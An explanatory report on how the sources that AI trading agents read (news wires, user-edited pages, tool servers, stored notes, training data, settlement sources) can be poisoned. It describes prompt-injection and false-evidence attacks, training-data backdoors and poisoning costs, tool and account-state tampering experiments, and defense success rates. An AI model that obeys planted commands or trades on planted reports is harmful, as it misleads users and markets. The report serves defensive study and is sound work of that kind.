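# Poisoning the News and Data Sources That AI Trading Agents Read

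## How AI traders turn news into market prices

An AI trader is a program built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads information, makes a forecast and places orders. Some AI traders work on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on events such as elections, interest rate changes and football matches. AI traders get much of their information from news sites, web pages and data feeds, many of which outsiders can write to. Poisoning means planting or altering content in such a source so that a system reading it reaches the conclusion an attacker wants. If the system then trades on that conclusion, the content can move a market price, and the price can mislead people who never saw the content.

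### The contract and its price

A contract might pay $1 if a drug regulator approves a certain drug by June 30, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at $0.40, someone who buys it and holds it to the deadline will either lose $0.40 or gain $0.60. The buyer can also sell earlier at the going price, according to *Prediction markets*, a guide by the broker tastytrade. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if the drug isn't approved by the deadline, should cost about $0.60, because exactly one of the two contracts will pay $1.

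People usually read the $0.40 as a 40% chance of approval because traders on a prediction market set the price between them, unlike a bookmaker's odds, which the bookmaker sets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, describes the price in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) as the point where continuous buying and selling balance. Anyone who thinks 40% is too low has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) limits this reading to liquid markets, where many people stand ready to trade. In a thin market, a few orders can set the price, which may then reflect one trader's opinion.

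Now an AI trader forecasts a 55% chance of approval. If the forecast is right, each contract is worth $0.55 on average and costs $0.40, for an expected gain of $0.15 before fees. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a framework for testing trading agents on past data from prediction markets, gives the fee on Kalshi, a large US exchange, as 7% × price × (1 − price) for an order that fills at once, or about 1.7 cents here. The expected gain is larger than the fee, so the agent buys. Its order uses up the cheapest contracts on offer, the next seller wants $0.41 or $0.42, and the published price rises. The price now reflects the information behind the agent's forecast, and the exchange treats the order the same way whether that information came from a sound report or a false one.

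Distorted prices can do more harm in a decision market, because someone uses them to choose between policies or actions. A company choosing between a spring and an autumn launch might open one market on its yearly sales after a spring launch and another on its yearly sales after an autumn launch. It would pick the date with the higher forecast and cancel all trades in the other market. A distorted price can lead the company to choose the worse date, in addition to causing losses for traders.

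Ordinary prediction markets can play a looser version of this role. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CFTC argues that prices on a sports team's results could help nearby hotels and restaurants plan. But most of the money is on questions with little such use. *Are prediction markets good for anything* (Asterisk magazine, 2026) puts sports betting at roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume.

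### From question to order

AI traders differ in their details, but most run through a similar cycle. Suppose that the agent in the example has $10,000.

1. The agent takes a question from the exchange: the contract's wording, its deadline, the rules for settling it and the current prices. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave language models $10,000 accounts on Kalshi and let them trade there and on Polymarket, another large exchange. Each cycle also supplied the model's holdings and its recent gains and losses, and a new cycle began every 15 to 45 minutes.

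2. The model writes search queries, perhaps the drug's name together with "advisory committee" or "approval date". Some systems search once. Others, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) describe in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, run several agents that each send many queries, and then combine their forecasts.

3. The system searches an archive or the web and puts the passages it finds into the model's context, which is the text the model works from. This step is called retrieval, and it is the main point where outside text enters. Zhang and Stadie note that the commercial search services behind deployed systems index paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and low-reputation outlets along with the major publishers. Anyone can publish through these channels.

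4. The model weighs the passages and gives a probability, here 0.55. A sample prompt in *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a test of language models as traders, shows how close together the different materials sit. Market prices come first and a block of recent news follows, all in one run of text. The prices come from the exchange. The news comes from whoever wrote it.

5. The program compares the forecast with the market price and decides whether the gap is worth trading. Raven-Agent, an AI trader for Polymarket that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Forecasting*, also takes waiting time into account. The expected return on the drug contract is 0.55/0.40 − 1, or 37.5%. With ten days to go, Raven-Agent would rank the contract three times as high as with thirty.

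6. The program sets the size of the order. Raven-Agent stakes a quarter of the Kelly bet, which is the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if the probabilities are right. With forecast *p*, price *q* and bankroll *W*, the stake is ¼ × (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) × *W*. Here that gives ¼ × 0.15/0.60 × $10,000 = $625, enough for about 1,560 contracts. Raven-Agent cuts the stake further if the market cannot absorb it or if it breaks a cap.

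7. The program checks the order against its limits and sends it to the exchange. In Prediction Arena the code blocked any order that would put more than 15% of an account into one market, or that the account could not pay for. Checks like these bound the loss. They do not test whether the news was true.

The order produced by the formula in step 6 depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose the agent would have put the chance of approval at 0.30 if it had read only genuine news. It would then have bought the opposite contract at $0.60, with a 0.70 chance of being paid, and the formula gives $625 for that order too. A planted article that raises the forecast from 0.30 to 0.55 therefore turns a $625 order against approval into a $625 order for it. The code that compares, sizes and sends the order works correctly in both cases, so an operator who audits only that code will find nothing wrong.

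Besides retrieval, false news can affect an agent's trades through stored notes and, less directly, through the market price. The models in Prediction Arena could store notes and search them in later cycles, so a false report saved in a note might keep affecting trades after the article had disappeared from the web. One version of Raven-Agent's forecasting module combines the model's own estimate with the probability implied by the market price. If other traders have already pushed the price up in response to planted news, that version may raise its forecast without having read the news.

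### Three ways to manipulate a market

The oldest way to manipulate a price is to trade. A manipulator who wants the drug contract at $0.60 can keep buying until it gets there, or can place large orders and cancel them before they fill, which is called spoofing. Real purchases take money, and they give everyone who still believes the probability is 40% a reason to sell to the manipulator at the higher price. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, leave spoofing and similar tricks out of their study of AI traders because these target the mechanics of the exchange rather than the agent's reasoning.

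A manipulator can also change the event itself. For example, a referee who holds a contract on a penalty can award the penalty. The contract then pays out under its rules, and a trader who forecast the penalty is right, but mainly because of the referee's bet rather than the play. CFTC staff have warned that contracts may be at heightened risk of manipulation if they depend on the action of one person or a small group, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*.

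A manipulator can also spread false information and let other people do the trading. On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena write that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Trades by the tweet's readers caused the drop, without the hackers needing to buy or sell any shares.

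Poisoning belongs with this last method, whether the planted text tries to command the model (a hidden instruction) or gives it an untrue report to believe (false evidence). The attacker needs somewhere to publish that the agents read, but doesn't need a large bankroll or control over the event. The methods can overlap, since a poisoner may buy contracts first to profit from the price move. A contract's settlement source is the page, feed or authority it names as deciding whether it pays. Tampering with that source is a borderline case because it can both deceive the agents that read it and change who gets paid.

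Traders fell for false reports long before they had language models. The main change is that an agent can now retrieve an article and place an order without any person looking at the article. Wang and Saxena also emphasize speed, contrasting the three minutes that a supervised trading desk had in 2013 with an agent that reasons in milliseconds. That contrast seems overdrawn for many current agents. The models in Prediction Arena acted every 15 to 45 minutes, which would leave time for someone to call the drug regulator's press office, but an agent with permission to trade alone never prompts anyone to call.

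The agent is also poorly placed to make up for the absence of a human. It is instructed to treat news as evidence, so it is following those instructions when it acts on a plausible false report. It could search for confirmation, but in Zhang and Stadie's experiments, the systems that searched most thoroughly were also the most likely to find the planted article.

Wang and Saxena argue that thousands of agents now read the same feeds under nearly the same instructions, so one post could push many accounts into the same trade at once. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) gives some support for the premise. It describes a cryptocurrency market in which 3,505 accounts, funded by their users with real money, all ran on a single model, Qwen3-235B. But the users chose their own settings and wrote their own strategies, which may have kept the agents from acting as one. Wang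 and Saxena's roughly 10,000 test decisions measure what an agent does after it reads a planted item, not whether a crowd of agents would move a real price together. The size of that move would depend on how much money the agents control and how much the market can absorb.

### Who uses AI traders

Retail brokerages began allowing AI traders in 2026. In May, Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage, let customers start connecting agents from other companies to a separate trading account. At first, agents could trade only shares, but Robinhood promised to add event contracts (the kind traded on prediction markets) later. Robinhood states in its terms that an agent may place orders without the customer's input on each one, and that the company does not supervise or audit these agents. By late September, customers had opened more than 150,000 of these accounts.

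On September 29 Robinhood (2026) announced its own agents, inside its app, for people with no technical skill. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of its roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, while the company's announcement described the product as "coming soon" to eligible US customers. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but they can turn this requirement off at any time. One optional data service tracks emerging stories in social media chatter about thousands of stocks. With that service on and approval off, an agent could place an order based on a stranger's post without the customer reviewing it. Roberts adds that eToro, Public and Coinbase let users connect their own agents, and Wang and Saxena also list Interactive Brokers.

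Public has gone furthest in connecting retail agents to prediction markets. In September it began offering agents that trade Kalshi's contracts or use Kalshi's prices as a signal for the rest of a customer's portfolio. The agent turns the customer's request into fixed rules, which the customer must approve before they run as ordinary code (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). This removes much of the risk of poisoning at the moment of trading, since a planted article cannot rewrite an approved rule, but it does not protect the customer from a distorted price. A rule that sells shares when the odds of an approval fall below 30% will sell them even if the odds fell because other people's agents were deceived.

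The prediction-market agents that researchers have described in detail are small. Raven-Agent traded on a live Polymarket account, and Zhang and colleagues judged the positions in Prediction Arena too small to influence prices. Consumer products also trade on these markets. CoinDesk's *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading* describes one of them, Polystrat, which trades on its owner's behalf. Zhang and Stadie call forecasting systems that retrieve news "widely deployed on prediction markets".

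Claims about AI agents' share of trading are hard to verify. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of ten cryptocurrency investment projects, found that the vast majority of the products sold as agents do not trade on their own. It also points out that a blockchain, the public ledger on which such trades appear, shows what an account did but not who or what started the trade. Polymarket also records its trades on a blockchain, so outsiders can't tell how many agents started by counting transactions there. Robinhood reports that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, but looking up a share price counts as a use, and the company does not say how many uses are orders.

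## Listing what an agent reads and who can write to it

To judge how easily someone could poison an agent, an operator first needs a list of everything the agent reads. Its forecasts and orders depend on news, prices, the programs that fetch data, the agent's own notes and what the model learned in training. A stranger can write to some of these for free, but changing others would require breaking into a system.

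### Building the inventory

An operator should use the agent's logs to list what the agent reads, because the documentation may be wrong. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, seven of which came with code. In four of those seven, the code lacked a component that the paper or documentation described. For each forecast, the logs should include the full text that enters the model's context, with the address and time of every passage.

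Running each question several times also helps, because the model's search queries change from run to run. Some pages will still turn up repeatedly. Suppose an agent handles 20 questions about drug approvals and retrieves the same patient forum thread for 12 of them. The thread's recurrence is then 60%. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) applies this measure to AI research agents. The operator should check that thread early, because one false comment there could reach 12 forecasts.

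Each source then needs four entries:

- Who can write to it? This includes anyone who could take over an account or a site, as hackers did with the Associated Press's Twitter account.
- What would it cost an outsider, in money, time and access?
- How soon would the agent see a change? For a page found by search, the delay includes the wait until the search service indexes the new version and the wait until the agent searches again.
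- If someone corrects the source, does the correction reach the agent?

How often an agent reads a page matters most when false edits are short-lived. If a false edit made at a random moment stays up for *T* minutes, and the agent reads the live page every *c* minutes, the chance that the agent reads the edit is *T*/*c*, or 100% once *T* reaches *c*. A five-minute edit has a one-in-six chance of reaching an agent that reads the page every half hour. An agent that uses a search index instead may never see the edit, or may keep seeing it long after the page is corrected.

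The table below is an inventory for the drug contract from the previous section. It assumes an agent that makes a new forecast every 30 minutes, uses a commercial search service, follows a live social feed and keeps notes. The entries are illustrative, and an operator would replace the delays with measured ones.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Cost to an outsider | When the agent sees a change | Does a correction reach the agent? |
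|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's approvals page (settlement source) | The regulator's web staff | A break-in or a corrupt insider | At the next 30-minute check | Yes, but perhaps after the contract has paid |
| Major news site | Its journalists and editors | Deceiving a reporter or taking over an account | Minutes to hours, after indexing | If the site corrects the same page and the agent searches again |
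| Syndicated feed | Every outlet that supplies it | Whatever the least careful outlet requires | Minutes to hours | Often not, since each site holds its own copy |
| Paid press-release wire | Any customer who passes the wire's checks | A fee | Minutes to hours | Only if the search also returns the retraction |
| Social posts | Anyone with an account | Almost nothing | Seconds to minutes | Rarely, since a deleted post leaves nothing to read |
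| The drug's Wikipedia article | Almost anyone | Almost nothing | At the next visit, or later through a search index | Yes, once editors revert the page and the agent reads it again |
| Exchange's price feed | Anyone who trades | Money at risk in the trades | At the next cycle | Yes, if other traders push the price back |
| Tool server that fetches the data | Whoever runs or updates it | Compromising the supplier | Immediately | Only after the operator finds the fault |
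| The agent's stored notes | The agent, using any source above | As little as the cheapest source | At the next cycle | No, unless someone deletes the note |
| The model's training data | Anyone whose pages the developer collects | Little per page, but over many pages | Months later, in a new model | Not before retraining, and perhaps only in part |

An inventory like this applies to one contract and one version of the agent. A weather contract would need rows for sensors, and switching search suppliers can quickly change much of the list.

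### News sites, wires and social feeds

The source named in the log may not have written the text. A story on a large news site may have come from a syndicated feed, which may have taken it from a press release that a customer paid to distribute. The inventory should record who could have first written each item. Otherwise, five sites carrying the same release will look like five sources. None of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes both checking where a report came from and comparing it with other sources before trading.

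Control of a site can also change without any visible sign. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that attackers already buy lapsed domains, including some that once belonged to banks, to exploit the trust people still place in them. A small trade journal that closed last year could still be on an agent's list of approved sites. The operator should record who owns each domain and check again from time to time.

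Corrections spread poorly through all these channels. When a news site corrects an article, copies elsewhere stay unchanged. When a company disowns a false release, its denial is a separate item, so an agent that searches for "drug approved" may get the release and miss the denial.

### Pages that users can edit

Anyone can add to a Reddit thread or a Wikipedia article, and agents often read these pages. Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions in 11 topic groups through STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three open deep-research agents that split a question into many searches and write a report from the results. Pages from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia made up 17% to 23% of what the systems retrieved. In at least 10 of the 11 groups, each system retrieved at least one user-written page for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in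 a group on product comparisons.

The researchers then tested the effect of altering one page's search snippet. They intercepted search results on their own machines, so nothing false went onto the web, and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the snippet. The systems retrieved the altered snippet in 57% to 76% of runs, and 22% to 37% of all reports named the invented product. In the abstract, the share of reports citing the snippet is given as 38% to 51%, but the detailed results show that this range is the share of reports naming the product among only the runs that retrieved the snippet. With STORM, 76.2% of runs retrieved the snippet and 48.6% of those named the product, which is 37.1% of all runs.

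Surrounding the planted text with more genuine text helped less than one might expect. When the systems received full Reddit threads, three of which ended with a longer planted passage, the passage made up at most 4% of the retrieved text. But 30% to 53% of the reports exposed to it named the product.

The exposure figures probably carry over to AI traders better than the rest. Most of the questions concerned things like restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, and none asked for a probability. The reports were written by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Even that model repeated some claims less often than others, naming an invented cryptocurrency investment in 0% to 30% of exposed reports. On weight-loss supplements, the searches retrieved no altered pages because few user-written pages recurred. An operator should therefore measure how often such pages recur in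 searches on the agent's own questions instead of relying on these averages.

Moderators and editors remove some false additions, often quickly on Wikipedia. Judging by data from Carlini and colleagues, about half of all reversions on the English Wikipedia come within five minutes, but roughly 35% take more than half an hour. By the formula above, an agent that reads the live page every 30 minutes is certain to see the edits that take longer than that to revert. The data leave out false edits that nobody reverts. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history and went undetected for over a decade.

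The obvious remedy is to drop user-written pages. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM, and the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2 because the system didn't search for replacements. The average quality score barely moved, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though they argue that blocking degrades the reports and warn that the score mainly reflects how well the model writes. For a trader, the useful test is whether forecasts get worse without these pages. The loss of accuracy could be small for an interest rate contract and large for one on a local election, where a town forum may have news that no newspaper carries.

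### Data feeds, tools and memory

An agent gets numbers through a tool server, a program that answers requests such as "get the price of this contract" or "list my holdings". An outsider usually has to break into the server to change what it returns, unless the operator has installed a tool that the outsider supplies. But the model is even less likely to spot a false number than a false article, because a number has no wording or author to judge.

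In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tampered with these parts one at a time. Their agents started with $5,000 each and traded about 100 large US stocks on replayed prices from a single October. In the type they call adaptive, the model chose its own tools and steps. The procedural type went through fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution.

In the tool test, a compromised server worked normally until a set date and then reported that Microsoft and Apple shares had fallen by about 60%. The adaptive agent treated the drop as a buying opportunity and spent 78% of its cash. The next day the server reported normal prices, and the agent sold everything. The day after that, it acted as if it still held nine Apple shares and made no trades. The server could also supply matching social media posts, so comparing the posts with the prices would not have protected the agent. An inventory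 should note which channels pass through the same server, since one break-in can falsify all of them.

Yan and colleagues also added invented trades to the files in which the agents kept their trading history. The adaptive agent's return for the month fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the procedural agent's fell from 0.99% to -0.17%. An attacker needs access to the operator's system to edit those files, but can reach an agent's research notes more easily, because the agent writes them from what it has read. Since a note can outlast the false article behind it, each note should include the address of its source, so that the operator can find and delete everything that depended on a bad source.

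The largest loss came from false account state. The researchers changed only the holdings that the agent saw, not the true trading record. They always told the procedural agent that it held a certain stock, so it kept selling, built up a large bet against the stock in a rising market, and lost 61% of its money. They told the adaptive agent that it held none, so it kept buying. Because prices rose that month, its return improved from 7.81% to 9.83%, and an auditor who looked only at profit would have missed the attack.

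These returns come from one month of trading without fees, so the percentages mean little. Some comparisons are also weak. Yan and colleagues credit the procedural agent with partly resisting fake news because it still returned 5.83%, but they don't report how it did with genuine news. How the account-state attack worked matters more than the returns. On a prediction market, an agent shown a false holding of zero could buy the same contract in every cycle. A position cap would stop this only if the code reads the holding from the exchange's record rather than from the figure shown to the model.

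### The model's training data

An attacker can also try to influence what a language model learns in training, since developers train these models largely on web pages. Carlini and colleagues described two ways to do this, one of which uses expired domains. Many image collections are lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pictures, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can choose what later developers receive from it. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images.

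The other route is Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a false edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in it permanently, even if editors fix the page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, though bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. They also looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned an image collection through expired domains, and found none.

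Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that large models are no safer than small ones from false text in their training data. Large models had seemed safer because the false text would be a smaller share of that data. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and mixed in a fixed number of poisoned documents. The attack worked at every size with 250 documents, which were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, but failed with 100.

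The 250 documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models otherwise behaved normally and didn't learn any false information. To use such a backdoor against an AI trader, an attacker would still have to get the trigger into something the agent reads, and the gibberish would more likely stop an order than cause a profitable one.

Getting 250 documents into the training data is a separate problem. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds of doing so through comments on public web pages. About 3.4% of pages have a comment section, 71.9% of planted comments survive the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those get through the developer's filters. The combined rate is about 0.13%, so landing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. They give a range of 100,000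 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting. They also trained small models on text favoring one company over a rival. The models picked up the preference, but later training to follow instructions removed much of it, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and under 15% in one with 709 million.

A false belief also affects a model's decisions less than its direct answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, with 1,000 statements for each country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. They then had each model answer yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and used a fixed rule to pick a capital from the answers. The rule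 picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements.

At a lower dose, models also answered correctly when asked directly about some facts, yet still made wrong choices based on them. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained models on the truth, the models gave the correct fact again, but the decisions that depended on it did not fully recover. Asking a model whether a claim is true is therefore a poor way for auditors to check how it will trade.

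Poisoning the training data is a clumsy way to move the price of a dated contract. An article planted where the agent searches can work the same afternoon. To make the drug contract rise in June through training data, an attacker would need a developer to collect the false text, keep it through filtering, train a model on it and release the model, and would then need traders to adopt it, all before June 30. The contract may not exist when the developer collects the data. The attacker also can't choose the day on which the price moves, so they don't know when to buy. By the time traders use the model, the agent will also be reading recent news that may contradict the old falsehood.

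Poisoning training data is better suited to slower aims, such as making models trust a certain outlet or distrust a certain drug company, which could tilt many forecasts slightly. Operators who train their own forecasting model on scraped news have more reason to worry, because scraped pages reach the model more directly and they choose the data themselves. Souly and colleagues found that in this later training, too, an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

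### The settlement source

For most sources, an agent should ask whether the report is true. For the settlement source it also has to ask what the source will show when the contract settles, because the contract pays on that. The chance of being paid is

P(pays) = P(event) × P(source shows it | event) + P(no event) × P(source shows it | no event).

The last term is usually small enough to ignore, but not for unlikely events. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening, and the source would certainly show it if it happened but also has a 0.2% chance of showing it by mistake. The contract is then worth about 0.3 cents, and two-thirds of that comes from the possible mistake.

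For example, a Polymarket contract paid $1 if Russia captured a particular road intersection in Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on November 15, 2025. The settlement source was an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, a research organization in Washington, and the intersection counted as captured if any part of it was red on the map. Polymarket Explorer, a site that displays the exchange's contracts and trades, lists 576 traders and $289,000 in volume for the contract.

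The Institute for the Study of War has confirmed only part of what happened. Its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), published on November 17, acknowledged that someone made an unauthorized edit to the map on the night of November 15–16, Eastern time. The edit was gone before normal work began on November 16. The institute apologized and began posting a note on the map whenever staff are making changes, and another once the day's version is final. It did not identify the place affected, the person responsible or a motive, or mention betting.

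According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed a false Russian advance on Myrnohrad, which disappeared after the bet resolved. 404 Media inferred from this sequence that someone had altered the map to win bets. Its timing doesn't match the institute's. It put the apparent capture just before 10:48 UTC on November 15, early morning in Washington and well before the night the institute named.

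Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* added that the institute removed a researcher's name from its website on November 18. An unnamed source indicated that the researcher had been fired, but the institute did not confirm this, and no one has publicly shown that the researcher placed a bet or took money from someone who did. Responsible Statecraft put possible profits at up to 33,000%, which implies buying at about 0.3 cents. It also reported $1.3 million in bets, far more than this contract's volume, perhaps because it counted related contracts. The institute told 404 Media that it strongly objects to people using its maps to settle bets.

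None of these accounts involves AI traders, but an agent that trusted the altered map and bought the contract would have collected the payout despite being wrong about the war. A more careful agent that compared other maps and bet against the capture would have lost its stake.

Better wording might have prevented the payout, but the original wording was not careless. It already stated that "any temporary glitches or errors in the map will not be considered" and that once Russia had captured the intersection, any later loss of control wouldn't count. When red shading appears and then vanishes, these two rules lead to opposite outcomes, so someone has to decide whether the map was wrong or the front line moved. A backup map could be used only if the institute's map went offline, not if it was online but wrong.

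A later contract on the village of Myrne (reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Will Russia enter Myrne by...?*) keeps the sentence about glitches and adds a test that is easier to apply. The shading "must persist through the next full ISW daily update cycle". If the institute skips a day, the shading has to last until the next final version. Under that rule, an edit that vanished before the next day's work would not have counted, though an unauthorized edit that survived the next update still might.

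Operators can check a contract for these points before they let an agent trade it. The inventory's entry for a settlement source should record the exact page or feed, who can change it, when the contract reads it, how long a reading must last, whether a later correction counts, and when a backup takes over. For contracts on the institute's map, the agent should also save the note on whether the day's edits are final.

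A settlement source can also be a physical instrument. On April 6 and 15, 2026, a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded sudden jumps in temperature. Polymarket had contracts on the city's highest temperature each day. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026) reported that the April 15 reading rose above those everywhere else in Paris, and that one anonymous user who had bet on a high of 22°C won $21,398. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that total betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual amount for such contracts that month.

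The French weather agency, Météo-France, inspected the station and complained to the police of tampering. It told DL News that it based the complaint on physical findings on one instrument and an analysis of the sensor's data. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reported that the agency suspected a betting scam. In late April the police were still investigating and the method was still guesswork, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Readings elsewhere in Paris stayed lower, so an agent that compared nearby stations could have noticed the anomaly, but as in Myrnohrad, it still would not have known which side would be paid.

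When a contract settles on a market price, someone can change the settlement source by trading. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays if Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. After the contract launched in February 2026, large Bitcoin orders began arriving on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the last ten seconds of each window, and part of the price move reversed soon afterward. In the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close lost 34% of the time when the late orders ran against it, compared with 1% normally.

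They identified 821 accounts that profited from the suspicious windows, by $8.2 million over two months. The profits are only indirect evidence of what the owners intended, but a later rule change supports the inference. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and soon fixed the averaging period at the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moves the result only a sixth as much. The unusual late trading largely disappeared. The same method picked out 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in suspicious windows in the 79 days before the change, and those accounts made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some drop was likely anyway, because the method selects accounts that had just done well, but the remaining late pushes also stopped deciding who won.

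## Distinguishing hidden instructions from false evidence

An outsider who can write to one of an agent's sources can plant either a hidden instruction for the model to follow or false evidence, which is an untrue report with no command in it. Security researchers have mostly studied hidden instructions, which they call indirect prompt injection, and AI companies now train their models to ignore them. An agent with excellent protection against hidden instructions can still act on a false report, so an operator has to test for each separately.

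### Two comments on one web page

Suppose an agent trades a contract that pays $1 if a city's marathon takes place on Sunday. Its operator has told it to take orders from no one else and to base its forecasts on the news. On Friday the agent retrieves a running club's web page, where anyone can comment.

If a commenter writes a line telling AI programs to sell the contract, an agent that obeys breaks its rules against taking orders from strangers. The line contains no information about the race, so the agent should ignore it whether or not the race goes ahead. Software can look for lines like this without knowing anything about marathons.

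The commenter could instead write, falsely, that the organizers have called off the race because part of the course is flooded. An agent that sells after reading this has followed both rules. If the comment were true, selling would be the right decision, and an agent that ignored such news would be useless. To find out that the comment is false, someone has to check with the organizers or another person who knows.

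An auditor who finds a suspicious passage can ask whether it would still be an attack if every statement in it were true. The command would still be an attack, but the cancellation notice would be news. Some passages, such as invented advice to sell that is attributed to an analyst, are hard to classify because they make a false claim and also push the agent to act.

### Defenses against hidden instructions

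Mixing instructions with data caused security problems before language models existed. Telephone networks once carried control signals and voices on the same line, so callers could operate the network by whistling. This ended only when AT&T redesigned its switches in the 1980s to carry control signals on a separate channel, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into fields meant for data. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately.

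Greshake and others showed in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that applications built on language models are open to the same kind of attack. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation, because the application fetches the attacker's web page or email and passes it to the model. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) objects that current defenses impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. A model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so the agency thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be.

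Most defenses try to restore the missing separation between instructions and data. Developers can put markers around outside text and tell the model to treat it as data. They can also train the model to rank instructions by source, so that a developer's guidance outranks a line on a web page. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains this approach. *ResumeShield* (2026) lists designs that build the ranking into the model itself, but these require training the model, which most operators can't do. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests for agents, also includes classifiers that flag attacks and a step that rewrites outside text in neutral, factual language.

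The table applies these defenses to the two comments about the marathon. Its last column is inferred from how each defense works, not from test results.

| Defense | Effect on the planted command | Effect on the false cancellation notice |
|---|---|---|
| Markers around outside text | The model is more likely to ignore it | None, since the notice is data |
| Training to rank instructions by source | The model is more likely to ignore it | None, since the notice gives no instruction |
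| Classifier for attacks | Flags it if it resembles known attacks | Usually none |
| Neutral rewriting | Usually removes it | Keeps the false claim, perhaps in calmer words |
| Limits enforced outside the model | Reduce the damage if the model obeys | Reduce the damage if the model believes it |

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes complete success as a state in which the model reads outside text for information but the text cannot change the model's goals or permissions. In the marathon example, such an agent would ignore the command, read the cancellation notice for information, and then sell the contract.

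Current models still fall short of that goal. According to *NetInjectBench* (2026), researchers built the first standard tests for agents in 2024, and by 2025 others had shown that attackers could get past several defenses by adapting to them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

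Contestants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to cause. Someone commenting on a running club's page would know much less. But even a 0.5% success rate means one success in 200 attempts, and contestants kept succeeding at a steady rate throughout the contest, so they were not running out of attacks that worked.

Newer models resist malicious commands better, but they have improved more against commands typed into the chat than against commands in outside content. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks it wrote. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but on 3.77% of attacks in content that an agent processes, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI reported that its successor, GPT-6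 Sol, was 97.13% robust to attacks in outside content, a failure rate of 2.87% (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

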